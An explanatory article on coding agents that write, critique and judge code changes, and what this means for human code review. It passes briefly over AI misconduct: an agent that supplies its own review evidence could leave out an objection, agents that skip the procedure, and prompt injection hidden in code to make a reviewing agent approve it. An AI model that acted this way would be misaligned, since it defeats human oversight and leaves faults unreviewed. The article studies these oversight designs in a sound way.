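# Coding agents that propose, critique and judge, and what they do to human code review

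## What the arrangement is and what code review is for

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. For most of its history, both the author and the reader were people. AI systems can now write whole changes by themselves, and some software teams have them review changes too. One agent writes the code, another criticises it, and a judge, which may be a third agent or a person, accepts or refuses the result and records why. If agents check each other's code, does a person have less to check, or different things to check?

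People who work with these systems disagree about the role of human code review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled blog articles and Reddit threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Some people in the sample expect human review to become the bottleneck, because agents produce code faster than anyone can read it. Others would hand the reviewing to agents as well, and still others worry that developers will stop understanding their own programs.

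*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model can open and edit files, run commands, read the error messages and try again, until it reaches its goal or hits a stopping condition. It can also run the test suite, a collection of small programs that execute the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A passing suite is good evidence that the code works in the cases somebody thought to test, but only weak evidence that it works in others. When a change is ready, its author (human or agent) submits it as a pull request, which shows the edited lines against the old ones and includes a description of what they do. Reviewers comment and ask for corrections. Merging the pull request adds the change to the shared copy of the code, which the rest of the team then builds on.

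### What reviewers are supposed to do, and what they do

Formal code review goes back to 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure in use at IBM. An inspection took about four people with fixed roles: the program's designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project to keep the review objective. They first studied the material alone. Then they met, and one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the design aloud, covering every branch of the logic, while the group looked for errors. Fagan insisted that the meeting was only for finding errors, not for solving them or weighing alternative designs. The moderator recorded each error's type and severity, wrote a report within a day, and later checked that the author had dealt with everything in it. If the fixes touched more than five percent of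 the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Fagan estimated that each inspection in systems programming took 90 to 100 person-hours. He justified this time by arguing that an error costs 10 to 100 times as much to fix in the last half of the process as in the first. He measured the benefit as "error detection efficiency", the share of a product's errors that an inspection finds. On a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82 percent of the errors, unit testing found the other 18 percent, and no more turned up in six months of use. In a systems programming case, inspections found about two thirds. Both figures are upper limits, because nobody can count the errors that were never found. Fagan also warned that IBM's operating-system data might not carry over to other situations.

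Few teams can spare four people and a meeting for every change. Most now use a lighter process, in which a colleague opens the pull request in a review tool when there is time and types comments beside the lines. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, studied this practice at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 developers and testers, surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorting 570 review comments by subject. Of the programmers, 44 percent ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing, and 39 percent ranked improving the code first, through changes such as making it more readable and consistent or removing dead code. The programmers ranked finding better solutions, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership of the code lower.

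Monperrus, who argues that agents have made human review redundant, condenses this list to four aims: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of its own code. The last two have little to do with the quality of the change under review. A reviewer who reads a change to an unfamiliar part of the program learns how that part works, so the team then has a second person who can maintain it. One developer whom Bacchelli and Bird observed had added his team's mailing list as an optional reviewer just so that everyone would hear about the change before it went in.

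The reviewers' comments did not match their ranking of reasons for review. In the sample, 29 percent of comments were about code improvement and 14 percent, or 78 comments, were about defects. Of those 78, 65 concerned small logic errors such as a wrong condition, and only five concerned security. The second most common category overall was questions and answers about the purpose of a change. Bacchelli and Bird think this points to the reason for the mismatch. Programmers told them that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other aim of review. Reviewers who lack that understanding can still comment on formatting. Unfamiliar files also take longer to review, according to 91 percent of the programmers.

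Two years later, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), also from Microsoft, claimed that reviews often fail to find functional problems that should block a change. It reported that about 15 percent of review comments indicate a possible defect. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply on the blog Entropic Thoughts, objects that this figure doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers find. The objection seems right. If a change has three bugs and a reviewer leaves twenty comments, three of which identify those bugs, only 15 percent of the comments are about defects, but the reviewer has found every bug. So the Microsoft percentages don't contradict Fagan's 82 percent, because they measure something else.

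They do show that most review comments are not about defects, and the interviews at Microsoft also show that the defects reviewers catch tend to be shallow. This complicates any comparison with agents, because an agent could match a human reviewer at reporting defects without anyone on the team learning how the new code works.

### The roles, and two ways for a judge to be wrong

In the arrangement with several agents, the proposer writes the change. The critic looks for faults in the proposer's work or in another agent's review of it. Each fault it reports is called a finding, whether or not the fault is real. The judge, an agent or a person, decides whether to accept the change, return it to the proposer or pass it to a human. Passing it to a human is called escalation, and happens when the agents disagree or are unsure, or when the risk is high. An orchestrator, which can be an ordinary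 program or another agent, calls the others in order and enforces the rules of the exchange, such as the maximum number of rounds. The decision log records the proposal, the objections and the decision, with the reasons and evidence for it.

Parts of this arrangement resemble the inspections Fagan described in 1976. His moderator ran the inspection much as an orchestrator does, and wrote a report listing the errors. The separate judge is newer. Fagan's team decided during the meeting whether something was an error, and the author then had to fix it.

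A judge makes a false accept when it passes a faulty change, and a false reject when it refuses a sound one. The table shows the four possible outcomes for 100 changes, 20 of them faulty. The numbers are invented.

| | Change is sound | Change is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | Correct accept: 76 | False accept: 8 |
| Judge refuses | False reject: 4 | Correct reject: 12 |

The two errors have different consequences. A false accept puts a fault into the shared code, where it may go unnoticed for months, while a false reject sends the proposer to repair something that works or takes up a person's time. Similarly, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that when a judge's verdicts are used to train another model, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.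 False accepts are also harder to notice. A proposer can contest a rejection immediately, but a team learns of a false accept only when something breaks or somebody looks again. Researchers avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers.

They often compress such a table into a single number, F1. Take faulty changes as the thing to detect. The judge refused 16 changes and 12 of them deserved it, so its precision is 12/16, or 0.75. There were 20 faulty changes and it caught 12, so its recall is 12/20, or 0.60. (Fagan's error detection efficiency is recall, counted over errors.) F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

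F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays near the lower of its two inputs. A judge that refused all 100 changes would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, so its F1 would be 0.33. A critic's F1 is calculated the same way, with findings in place of changes.

A judge that accepted all 100 changes without looking would catch no faults but still be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the judge in the table. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for faulty items and the F1 for sound ones, which is about 0.80 for the judge in the table and 0.44 for the one that accepts everything. Neither accuracy nor macro-F1 accounts for how serious an error is, so a team responsible for payment code might reasonably prefer a judge with a lower F1 and fewer false accepts.

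### Where the idea comes from

The judge comes from work on how people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the problem that a human may be unable to tell whether a system's answer is good. A second system could point out flaws in the answer, but the human may be unable to judge those criticisms either, and the criticisms may themselves be flawed. The paper proposes a debate between two agents. Both see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, so that one wins and the other loses.

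"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents asked where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The human judge didn't need to think of the passport problem. The judge follows one line of attack and defence rather than the full list of arguments for each place, and the agents have a strong incentive to choose that line well.

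All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. One of their mathematical examples shows why it might. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. One agent gives a total for the whole range and a total for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first agent then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats until the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about n steps.

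In general, a judge that can only do quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle problems in the class NP when a single agent presents its evidence. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. Their only experiment was small. The judge was an image classifier that could see just six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate between agents raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

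They meant debate mainly as a way of training. Once the agents had learned to win debates, the agents could answer questions without debating. They also expected human time to run short, and suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates. A software team that puts a critic and a judge on each pull request has adopted the idea of a model judge, but it uses debate to check each piece of work rather than to train the agents.

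Having a model criticize its own work, with no opponent, is simpler to set up. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote an answer, commented on it and revised it using the comments, for up to four rounds. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. When the task was to make programs run faster, the share of programs GPT-4 improved rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. On mathematics the gain was almost nothing (92.9 to 93.1 percent for GPT-4) because the models failed to find their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, gains rose to five points or more. These are old models and the sizes of the effects have surely changed, but the experiment separates the skill of revising an answer from the skill of noticing that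 it needs revision.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests a method in which several copies of a model each answer a question alone, then read the others' answers and update their own. After a couple of rounds, the copies almost always agree. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67.0 percent for a single copy to 81.8 percent. A majority vote without discussion reached only 69.0 percent, so most of the gain on this task came from the discussion. On school mathematics the margin over voting was smaller, 85.0 against 81.0 percent, and within the reported error. Du and colleagues also found the models rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them less ready to change their answers led to longer discussions and better final answers.

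Researchers also call this method debate, which is unfortunate because it has no judge. Elasky and colleagues distinguish debate before a judge from round-robin discussion with majority voting, and put the method of Du and colleagues in the second group. The two methods give agents nearly opposite incentives. An agent that abandons its answer loses in the game of Irving and colleagues, whereas agents in the discussion method are prompted to update their answers.

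The difference between a vote and a judge matters when one of three agents finds a real fault in the code that the other two missed. If the agents vote, the fault goes through unless that agent persuades at least one of the others, and if the models are agreeable, the others may well persuade it instead. If a judge decides, one objection can be enough, provided the critic can support it, for example with an input that crashes the program. A false objection can also succeed if the judge accepts it without checking.

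## How a proposer, a critic and a judge handle one code change

In this invented example, an online shop takes card payments through a gateway, a payment company's service that receives a request, charges the card and replies. Sometimes no reply arrives within ten seconds and the customer sees an error, so the shop's developer asks a coding agent to change the code to resend the request when that happens. The agent's change has a fault that programmers of payment systems know well.

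The agent, acting as proposer, submits this:

```python
1  def charge(order, gateway):
2      for attempt in range(3):
3          try:
4              return gateway.post("/charges", amount=order.total,
5                                  card=order.card, timeout=10)
6          except Timeout:
7              if attempt == 2:
8                  raise
```

The code tries the request on lines 4 and 5 up to three times. If no reply arrives within ten seconds, the request fails with a `Timeout` error. Line 6 catches the error and the loop starts again. If the third attempt also times out, line 8 passes the error to the rest of the program.

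The proposer adds three tests that use a fake gateway, a stand-in program that replies however the test requires and counts the charges it makes. The fake gateway replies at once in one test, times out twice before replying in another, and times out every time in the third. All three tests pass, and so does the rest of the suite.

In each of these tests, the timeout comes before the fake gateway has charged anything. A real timeout means only that no reply has arrived. The request may have been lost, or the gateway may have charged the card and then been slow to reply. If it has already charged the card, the next attempt charges the customer a second time.

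The critic reports this as a finding, citing line 6, which treats every timeout as a failed charge, and listing the events that lead to the second payment. The proposer replies that the retry is harmless because the gateway ignores duplicate requests, according to its documentation. The critic reads the same page and finds that the gateway recognises a duplicate only when both requests carry the same idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to mark them as one payment. The request on lines 4 and 5 has no key.

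The judge could now accept whichever account it finds more convincing. It returns the change instead, and asks for a test in which the gateway charges the card first and the timeout comes afterwards. The proposer writes one:

```python
def test_late_timeout_charges_once():
    gateway = FakeGateway(first_reply="charge, then time out")
    charge(order, gateway)
    assert gateway.number_of_charges == 1
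```

The judge has this test run on the disputed version, where it fails because the fake gateway has counted two charges. The failure settles the argument and shows that the test can detect the fault, which nobody would know if the proposer had written the test after the repair and run it only on the repaired code.

The repair adds one argument to the request, `idempotency_key=order.payment_id`. The shop creates a new `payment_id` each time a customer presses "Pay", so all three attempts carry the same key and separate purchases carry different keys. The new test now passes, and so do the old ones.

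The judge accepts the change and records two reservations. First, the fake gateway only imitates the documented rule about keys, so the test would pass even if the real gateway behaved differently. Second, if all three attempts time out, the customer still sees an error for a payment that may have gone through, and may press "Pay" again. The old code had that problem too, so it is no reason to reject the change. A person should decide what the shop shows such a customer, so the judge escalates that question separately.

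### A review that two agents must agree on

The proposer in the payment example argues with its critic, but in Qiu and Gill's *Adversarial Review* (2026) the proposer stays out of the argument. The main agent, which is the proposer, writes the code, a reviewer reads it (the critic's job in the payment example), and a critic checks the review. There is no separate judge. The change passes when the reviewer and the critic both find nothing wrong with it straight away.

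The protocol consists of two loops, one inside the other:

```
code = proposer writes version 1
repeat:
    # the code is frozen from here
    for round = 1 to 5:
        review  = reviewer reads the code, and the critic's last objection if any
        verdict = a new critic reads the code and the review
        if verdict is AGREE: leave the inner loop
    if round is 1 and verdict is AGREE and review lists no faults:
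        accept the code and stop
    # the code changes only here
    code = proposer edits the code to answer the review
```

In the inner loop, the reviewer and the critic exchange only text. The critic checks whether each fault the reviewer reported is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees with the review, the reviewer rewrites it and a new critic reads the new version. The loop is limited to five rounds to control cost. In the pseudocode, a review still in dispute after the fifth round is assumed to go to the proposer unchanged.

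On the payment change, the reviewer might approve because all the tests pass. The critic then points out that the reviewer missed the double charge, and cites line 6. The reviewer checks this and adds the finding to its review, and the critic agrees. The proposer sees the review only after that, and adds the key. The new version then gets a completely new review, because approval of one version doesn't carry over to the next.

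Qiu and Gill freeze the code so that the proposer can't edit it based on one reviewer's opinion before anyone has checked that opinion. Freezing also keeps the discussion simple, because "line 6" refers to the same line in every round.

The stopping rule requires a clean first pass. Suppose the reviewer raises a false alarm, the critic refutes it, and both agree in the second round that the code is sound. The code still goes back to the proposer, with a review that lists nothing to fix, and is then reviewed again. Qiu and Gill reason that a change isn't ready while two readers still need a discussion to approve it. That makes sense if the code caused the confusion, but if the reviewer made a mistake, the rule adds an extra review and may lead the proposer to change code that was fine.

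For larger tasks the procedure runs twice, first on a written plan and then on the code. In an experiment on real bug reports, Qiu and Gill required the plan to give the root cause with line references, the proposed fix, the alternatives considered, the risks, and the files to edit. A plan for the payment change would have had to list "retry after a timeout" before any code existed, so a reviewer could have asked at that point what happens if the charge has already gone through.

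### Two protocols with a separate judge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, took peer review of scientific papers as their model. They designed the protocol, whose name stands for Multi-Agent Review System, for exam-style questions. Qiu and Gill adapted it to code to compare it with their own. It works like this:

1. The author (the proposer) writes a solution. In the original version it also writes out its reasoning so that others can check the steps.
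2. Several reviewers, three in Qiu and Gill's version, read the solution at the same time without seeing each other's reviews. Each one accepts or rejects it, states how confident it is, and gives its reasons. A reviewer that rejects must identify the errors.
3. A meta-reviewer, which is the judge, reads the solution and all the reviews and makes the decision. If it rejects the solution, it gives the author reasons and suggestions.
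4. The author revises, and the new version goes back to the reviewers.

The process ends when the meta-reviewer accepts or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds, which Qiu and Gill set at two.

The reviewers never talk to the author. Wang and colleagues explain that direct discussion would use a lot more text and time, and that the author would have to sort through overlapping or contradictory comments when it should be revising. The meta-reviewer sorts them instead.

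Wang and colleagues also don't take a reviewer's stated confidence at face value, because language models tend to overstate it. They calculate a second figure from the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote the review. For a review of N tokens, it is:

confidence = exp[(1/N) × (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_N)]

The review's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A review of three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, would score the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. This score is harder to inflate than a number the reviewer chooses, but it measures how predictable the wording was to the model, so a false finding in predictable language can still score high.

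In Qiu and Gill's version, each reviewer rates its own confidence from 1 to 5. They instruct the meta-reviewer to treat this score only as a signal, since a reviewer "can be confidently wrong", and to weigh evidence rather than count votes. If two reviewers accept the payment change with a confidence of 5 because the tests pass, and a third rejects it with a 3 but cites line 6, a meta-reviewer that follows these instructions should still side with the third because it points to specific code.

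Elasky and Nakasako described proposer-critic debate on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, and Elasky and colleagues used it in their study of weak judges later that year. The proposer first writes a solution. The critic reads it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing. The two then give two rounds of speeches. In each round they speak simultaneously, without seeing each other's current speech but with access to everything from the round before, so neither gets the last word. The judge then reads the task, the solution and the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct.

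The agents choose their own positions, unlike in much earlier work on debate. Elasky and Nakasako object to assigning sides because they don't want to train models to argue deliberately for wrong answers. A critic that thinks the code is right can agree with it, and both agents then win if the judge accepts it. Elasky and Nakasako also tried a version with two proposers, each with its own solution, where the judge may accept both or reject both.

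In the payment case, the critic would disagree and describe the double charge in its first speech. The proposer, speaking at the same time, might claim that the gateway ignores duplicates. The critic could then point out the missing key in its second speech. Elasky and colleagues also tested a shorter form in which the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening position. That form leaves out both the claim about duplicates and its rebuttal.

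Proposer-critic debate produces a verdict on a finished answer, because Elasky and colleagues wanted verdicts that could serve as training signals. It has no step for repairing the answer, so a software team would have to add that and the rest of the process.

| | Adversarial Review | MARS, as adapted to code | Proposer-critic debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Reviewer and critic, by agreeing | Meta-reviewer | Judge |
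| Who answers whom | Reviewer and critic answer each other | Reviewers answer nobody | Proposer and critic answer each other |
| When the proposer edits | After any review that isn't a clean first pass | After a rejection | Never |
| What ends the process | A clean first pass | Acceptance, or the end of round two | The verdict after two rounds of speeches |
| Calls to a model for sound code | 3 | 5 | 7, or 3 without the speeches |

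The last row shows the number of calls if no agent raises a false alarm, counting each solution, review, position, speech or verdict as one call. A single call may still involve a long search through the program's files.

### Agreement, judgement and tests

Letting the two agents decide by agreement removes the need for a judge, but it pressures them to converge. Qiu and Gill saw a critic drop a real objection after a confident reply, and they later required their agents to ground disagreements in code. A separate judge doesn't have to agree with anyone, but it can still be wrong, and in MARS it receives the reviewers' findings unchallenged.

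How a judge decides depends heavily on its instructions. For programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues gave theirs four rules:

- Work through an example before deciding.
- Treat the proposer's defence of its own code as biased.
- Call the code wrong only if there is a concrete input on which it fails.
- When in doubt, lean towards calling it correct.

The first two rules mainly protect against false accepts, and the last two against false rejects. Requiring a failing input suits programming contests, where an input is usually a few lines of text. For the payment change, the input is a sequence of network events, and somebody has to build a fake gateway to reproduce it. A judge that applied the rule literally and had no way to request such a test might accept the change despite the double charge, for lack of proof.

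Running tests gives a firmer answer than agreement between the agents or a judge's decision, but the original payment tests all passed because nobody had thought to test for a late timeout. The critic's argument showed which test to write, and running that test could then show whether the argument was right. In Adversarial Review, the proposer runs the existing tests after the agents agree, and merges the change only if they pass. If the change affects only what appears on the screen, the proposer asks the user to try it on a device.

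Tests can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues ran an automated check on BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with tests, and it flagged problems in the description or tests of 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One description calls for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the test requires nine. If the proposer follows the description, a critic can truthfully object that the code fails the test, and a judge that looks only at test results will reject sound code. To avoid this, the judge has to compare the test with the description, and if they conflict, someone has to decide which one matches what the user wanted.

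### What each agent gets to read

An agent that has just written code has its own reasoning in its context, the text the model works from. If that reasoning includes the assumption that a timeout means no charge, the agent is likely to make the same assumption when it reviews the code. A newly started agent doesn't have that reasoning in its context.

Qiu and Gill therefore start a new critic each time, but give it the same material as the reviewer: the change, the project's documents, related code, and the earlier reviews from the same inner loop. The critic in the payment example could refute the proposer's claim about duplicates only because it had the gateway's documentation. With just the eight lines of code, it would have had to accept the claim or object without evidence. The reviewer may keep its memory between rounds, if the software permits, so that it can follow its own argument.

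MARS also separates its reviewers from each other. This stops an early mistake by one reviewer from spreading to the others, but a reviewer who spots the missing key can't alert them. In proposer-critic debate, the proposer and critic work from the same record of earlier rounds, so they can reply to and influence each other.

A new context makes an agent only partly independent. Qiu and Gill used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for every agent in their experiments. If that model tends to overlook late timeouts, a new copy of it may overlook them too. A team could use different models for the roles, or give one reviewer a narrow task such as listing what happens when each network call fails.

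### When to stop and when to call a person

The loop needs a limit on rounds, because a critic told to look for faults can nearly always find one to raise. What happens at the limit matters more than the exact number of rounds. In Qiu and Gill's version of MARS, the author agent revises the change after a second rejection, and the process ends without anyone reviewing that revision, even though the judge has just rejected the previous version. Even after an acceptance, the author agent rereads the change and may fix anything it notices, so it can introduce a new fault after the review is over.

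These rules are tolerable in an experiment, where hidden tests score the final code and nobody deploys it. In a working team, a change that runs out of rounds should go to a person or stay unmerged. Under Qiu and Gill's general instructions for Adversarial Review, the agent does escalate after seven inner rounds without agreement. For the experiment on bug reports, they set the limit at five inner rounds and two versions each of the plan and the code. The agent then stops, because there is no user to ask.

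It is reasonable to escalate a change to a person when the agents disagree, but this misses the cases where they all make the same mistake. If the reviewer and the critic had both overlooked the late timeout, the first pass would have found no problems with the payment change, and no person would have looked at it. None of the three protocols sends a change to a person because of what it could damage. A team can easily add such a rule, for example by requiring human approval for every change to the files that handle payments, whatever the agents decide. People would then also have to review many harmless changes to those files.

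Qiu and Gill put every change through the full procedure, even a one-line correction to the documentation. They suggest that a future version could start the review only when the proposer is uncertain or the change touches high-risk code. The second condition seems safer, because the proposer of the payment change wasn't uncertain and its tests gave it no reason to be.

### Rules in a program and rules in a document

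For some of their experiments, Qiu and Gill wrote the orchestrator as an ordinary Python program. It calls each agent in turn, inserts the code and the earlier reviews into a prepared prompt, and checks the last line of the answer for a verdict. The reviewer and the critic return only text, so they cannot edit the code during the inner loop.

For the experiment on bug reports, they wrote the same rules as a text document and gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The proposer reads the document and starts the reviewer and the critic itself, as subagents (separate agents that it calls for one task). This setup is easier to move from one coding agent to another, and it lets the proposer adapt to a complicated task. But the proposer is now also the orchestrator, so it decides what its reviewers read and when they have agreed, and the code stays frozen only if the proposer follows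 the document.

Qiu and Gill evidently expected agents to stray from the procedure. Their document lists sixteen thoughts that should make the agent stop and return to it, including "This change is too small to review", "The user is in a hurry" and "The critic is going to agree, let me start editing". They also acknowledge that current models sometimes forget or ignore instructions, especially when the context is nearly full. A long review with several rounds and full project documents can easily fill the context.

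A team can combine the two methods by having the agent run the discussion from a document while an ordinary program blocks the merge until it has a clean verdict and a passing test run. The program should collect both directly from the subagents and the test system, because a proposer that supplies its own evidence could leave out an objection.

### The critic in Google's Jules

Google used a simpler arrangement in Jules, its agent for writing code in the background while the user did something else. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes the critic that Google added in August 2025. Jules wrote a change, and the critic read the whole change and its description in a single pass. The critic flagged faults but didn't fix them. Jules responded to the feedback, the critic could read the new version, and the exchange continued until the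 critic had nothing left to flag. The user saw the code only after the exchange ended.

There was no separate judge, so a change counted as approved if the critic raised no objection. Korevec and colleagues give, as one example, a change that passes all its tests but fails on other inputs, which is the kind of fault in the payment change. But at launch the critic could not run code or use other tools, so it could have described the late timeout but not tested for it. Korevec and colleagues listed tool use as a future goal.

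They compare the design to actor-critic reinforcement learning, a training method in which one part of a system acts and another evaluates the action. The evaluation in that method changes the model, whereas the critic's feedback in Jules changed only the work in progress. An objection about timeouts in one task would therefore not by itself make Jules more careful in the next.

In September 2025, the critic began to take more context into account, and users could watch its evaluation step by step, according to Google's *Improved Jules Critic* (2025). Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent, added in January 2026, that read and refined each plan going ahead without human approval before Jules ran any code.

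A month later Google added a loop that ran on test results, described in *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026). When an automatic check failed on one of Jules's pull requests, Jules received the error, worked out a fix and submitted the change again without human involvement. Running such checks on every change is called continuous integration (CI). The loop would not have run on the original payment change, because that change passed every check.

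At the end of October 2026, Google announced that it would close Jules and merge it into its coding platform Antigravity (Europa Press, *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules*, 2026). TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* reports that existing projects will become read-only after 11 November 2027. Google's statement, translated in 凤凰网's *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026), contains no date. In it, Google promises to bring what it learned from Jules into Antigravity but doesn't mention the critic. Google never offered the critic as a replacement for a human reader. Korevec and colleagues told users to review the generated code carefully before using it, even after the critic had finished.

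## Three views of what agent review does for human reviewers

Monperrus would drop careful human review for most changes, though Google still asked Jules users to do it. Other developers would keep a person in charge of review but change what that person does. A third group thinks that when agents check each other's work, people still have plenty to do elsewhere and understand their own programs less well. Most of what these people have written is argument or personal experience, and some of them sell review tools.

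### Agents can replace routine human review

Monperrus published *The End of Code Review* in June 2026. It is an argument and reports no new experiment, as he says himself. He takes existing evidence of what coding agents can do and reasons from it in roughly five steps:

1. Code review has four aims, from finding defects to keeping the team aware of its code.
2. Agents can serve all four, faster and more cheaply than people can.
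3. When an agent has written the code, a person's approval gives only the appearance of assurance.
4. Agents multiply the amount of code, but people read no faster than before.
5. Human review of routine changes therefore costs more than it gives back, and an independent agent should take it over.

His main evidence that agents are good enough comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in Python projects. The share that the best systems could fix rose from under 2 percent to over 70 percent in about two years. This shows how well agents repair code, but is only indirect evidence of how well they review it. For reviewing, he cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which models' comments were about as good as trained reviewers' in a fair share of cases.

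He also lists advantages that don't depend on a benchmark. A human reviewer reads the changed lines, whereas an agent can read the whole file, the test suite, the history of every function and the documentation. If it finds a fault, it can write a fix and run the tests without waiting for someone to be available.

Monperrus would have agents spread knowledge by writing explanations and summaries of the program's structure at each merge. He thinks these would be more reliable than a busy colleague's hurried comments. He concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation, and suggests pair programming (two people writing code together) and mentoring to make up for it. He makes no separate argument about team awareness, and discusses security in its place when he goes through the aims one by one.

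His case against human approval starts with review's old guarantee that someone other than the author had independently checked the code. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that read well but contain an error nobody can see without running the tests or tracing data through the whole program. Most reviewers won't spend the effort needed to find it by reading, so they approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass.

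The payment change fits this description, since its eight lines were tidy and passed every test. But a reviewer who had worked with payment systems would probably have asked about late timeouts, so the value of human review depends on who does it. Monperrus's source for rubber-stamping is the 2015 Microsoft paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, which is too old to show how people review agent-written code.

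The argument about capacity is simpler. By his account, developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day for a response. If agents produce more changes, either the queue grows and the team loses the speed it wanted from the agents, or reviewers hurry and the team loses the quality that review was meant to protect.

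Monperrus gives no figures for his claim that costs now exceed benefits, but the reasoning is easy to write as an inequality. Reading a change is worth a person's time if

p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that the change still contains a fault after the agents have reviewed it, and h is the chance that the person finds that fault. L is the hours saved by finding it early, and c is the hours the reading takes. Suppose p is 4 percent, h is 25 percent, L is 20 hours and c is half an hour. Reading then saves 0.2 hours on average, which is less than the time it takes. Monperrus claims that p keeps falling as agents improve while c stays the same. If L is 200 hours, however, the same half hour of reading saves two hours on average.

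That is a good reason to sort changes by risk, as Monperrus does. He reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural decisions, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. He later adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Small features, bug fixes, updates to outside libraries and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) would need only an agent's approval. A change to how a shop charges cards would presumably still need a person's approval.

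Monperrus acknowledges that agents miss faults. A person who is unsure about a change usually says so, but a model may approve it. He proposes running several independent agents, possibly built on different models, and merging a change only if they all agree. He also wants reviewing agents trained to answer "I don't know" and to report a confidence that matches how often they are right.

He also accepts that a model may overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write, so he would have models specialised in security approve the security of a change. This doesn't cover ordinary logic errors such as the late timeout, and the only protection against those is the requirement that several agents agree. He has no full answer to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the code to make a reviewing agent approve it.

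Meta already runs a system, RADAR, that is close to what he proposes. According to the newsletter Engineering Enablement, RADAR combines a language model's review with conventional automatic checks, handles selected changes of low to medium risk, and sends riskier ones to people. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers later undid the merged changes about a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. The comparison favors RADAR because Meta gives it the changes least likely to cause trouble. But the figures show that a large company can merge many changes this way without an obvious disaster.

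### Agents look for faults and a person referees

Crosley runs the kind of pipeline Monperrus recommends and agrees with him that compulsory human approval is finished. But in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, he objects that the human work moves from inspecting the code to making sure it does what somebody intended, rather than disappearing.

Danjou runs Mergify, a company that sells software for merging pull requests, so he has a commercial interest in how teams review. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, he reports that he hasn't read a full set of changes line by line in weeks. A group of agents reviews each pull request first, each instructed to break the change in a different way. They look for missing error handling, operations that fail when they overlap, and cases the author didn't consider. Danjou then decides which objections matter.

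He doesn't trust the reviewing agents individually, just as he doesn't trust the agent that wrote the code. They share a base model and therefore blind spots, and they raise false alarms. He still sees value in their reviews because a reviewer is useful if it raises a single doubt worth a second look, whereas an author has to get everything right at once.

Suppose a change depends on 20 details and the author gets each one right 99 percent of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, so nearly one change in five has a fault. Now suppose five agents review a faulty change, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing the fault. If they miss faults independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If they share blind spots, the chance is lower, possibly much lower.

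The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each agent wrongly objects to 10 percent of correct changes, at least one of five agents will object to 41 percent of them. Someone or something must then tell real faults from imagined ones, the part of the job Danjou calls refereeing.

He relies on two further safeguards. The first is a set of conventional automatic checks that he has written and read himself, and that give the same result every time. The second is his own last look at the change, when he asks whether it fits what people at the company know but have never written down. His examples are the reason for an ugly design choice two years ago, a customer who left because of an earlier version of the feature, and an agreement in a chat thread to leave part of the program alone until a release.

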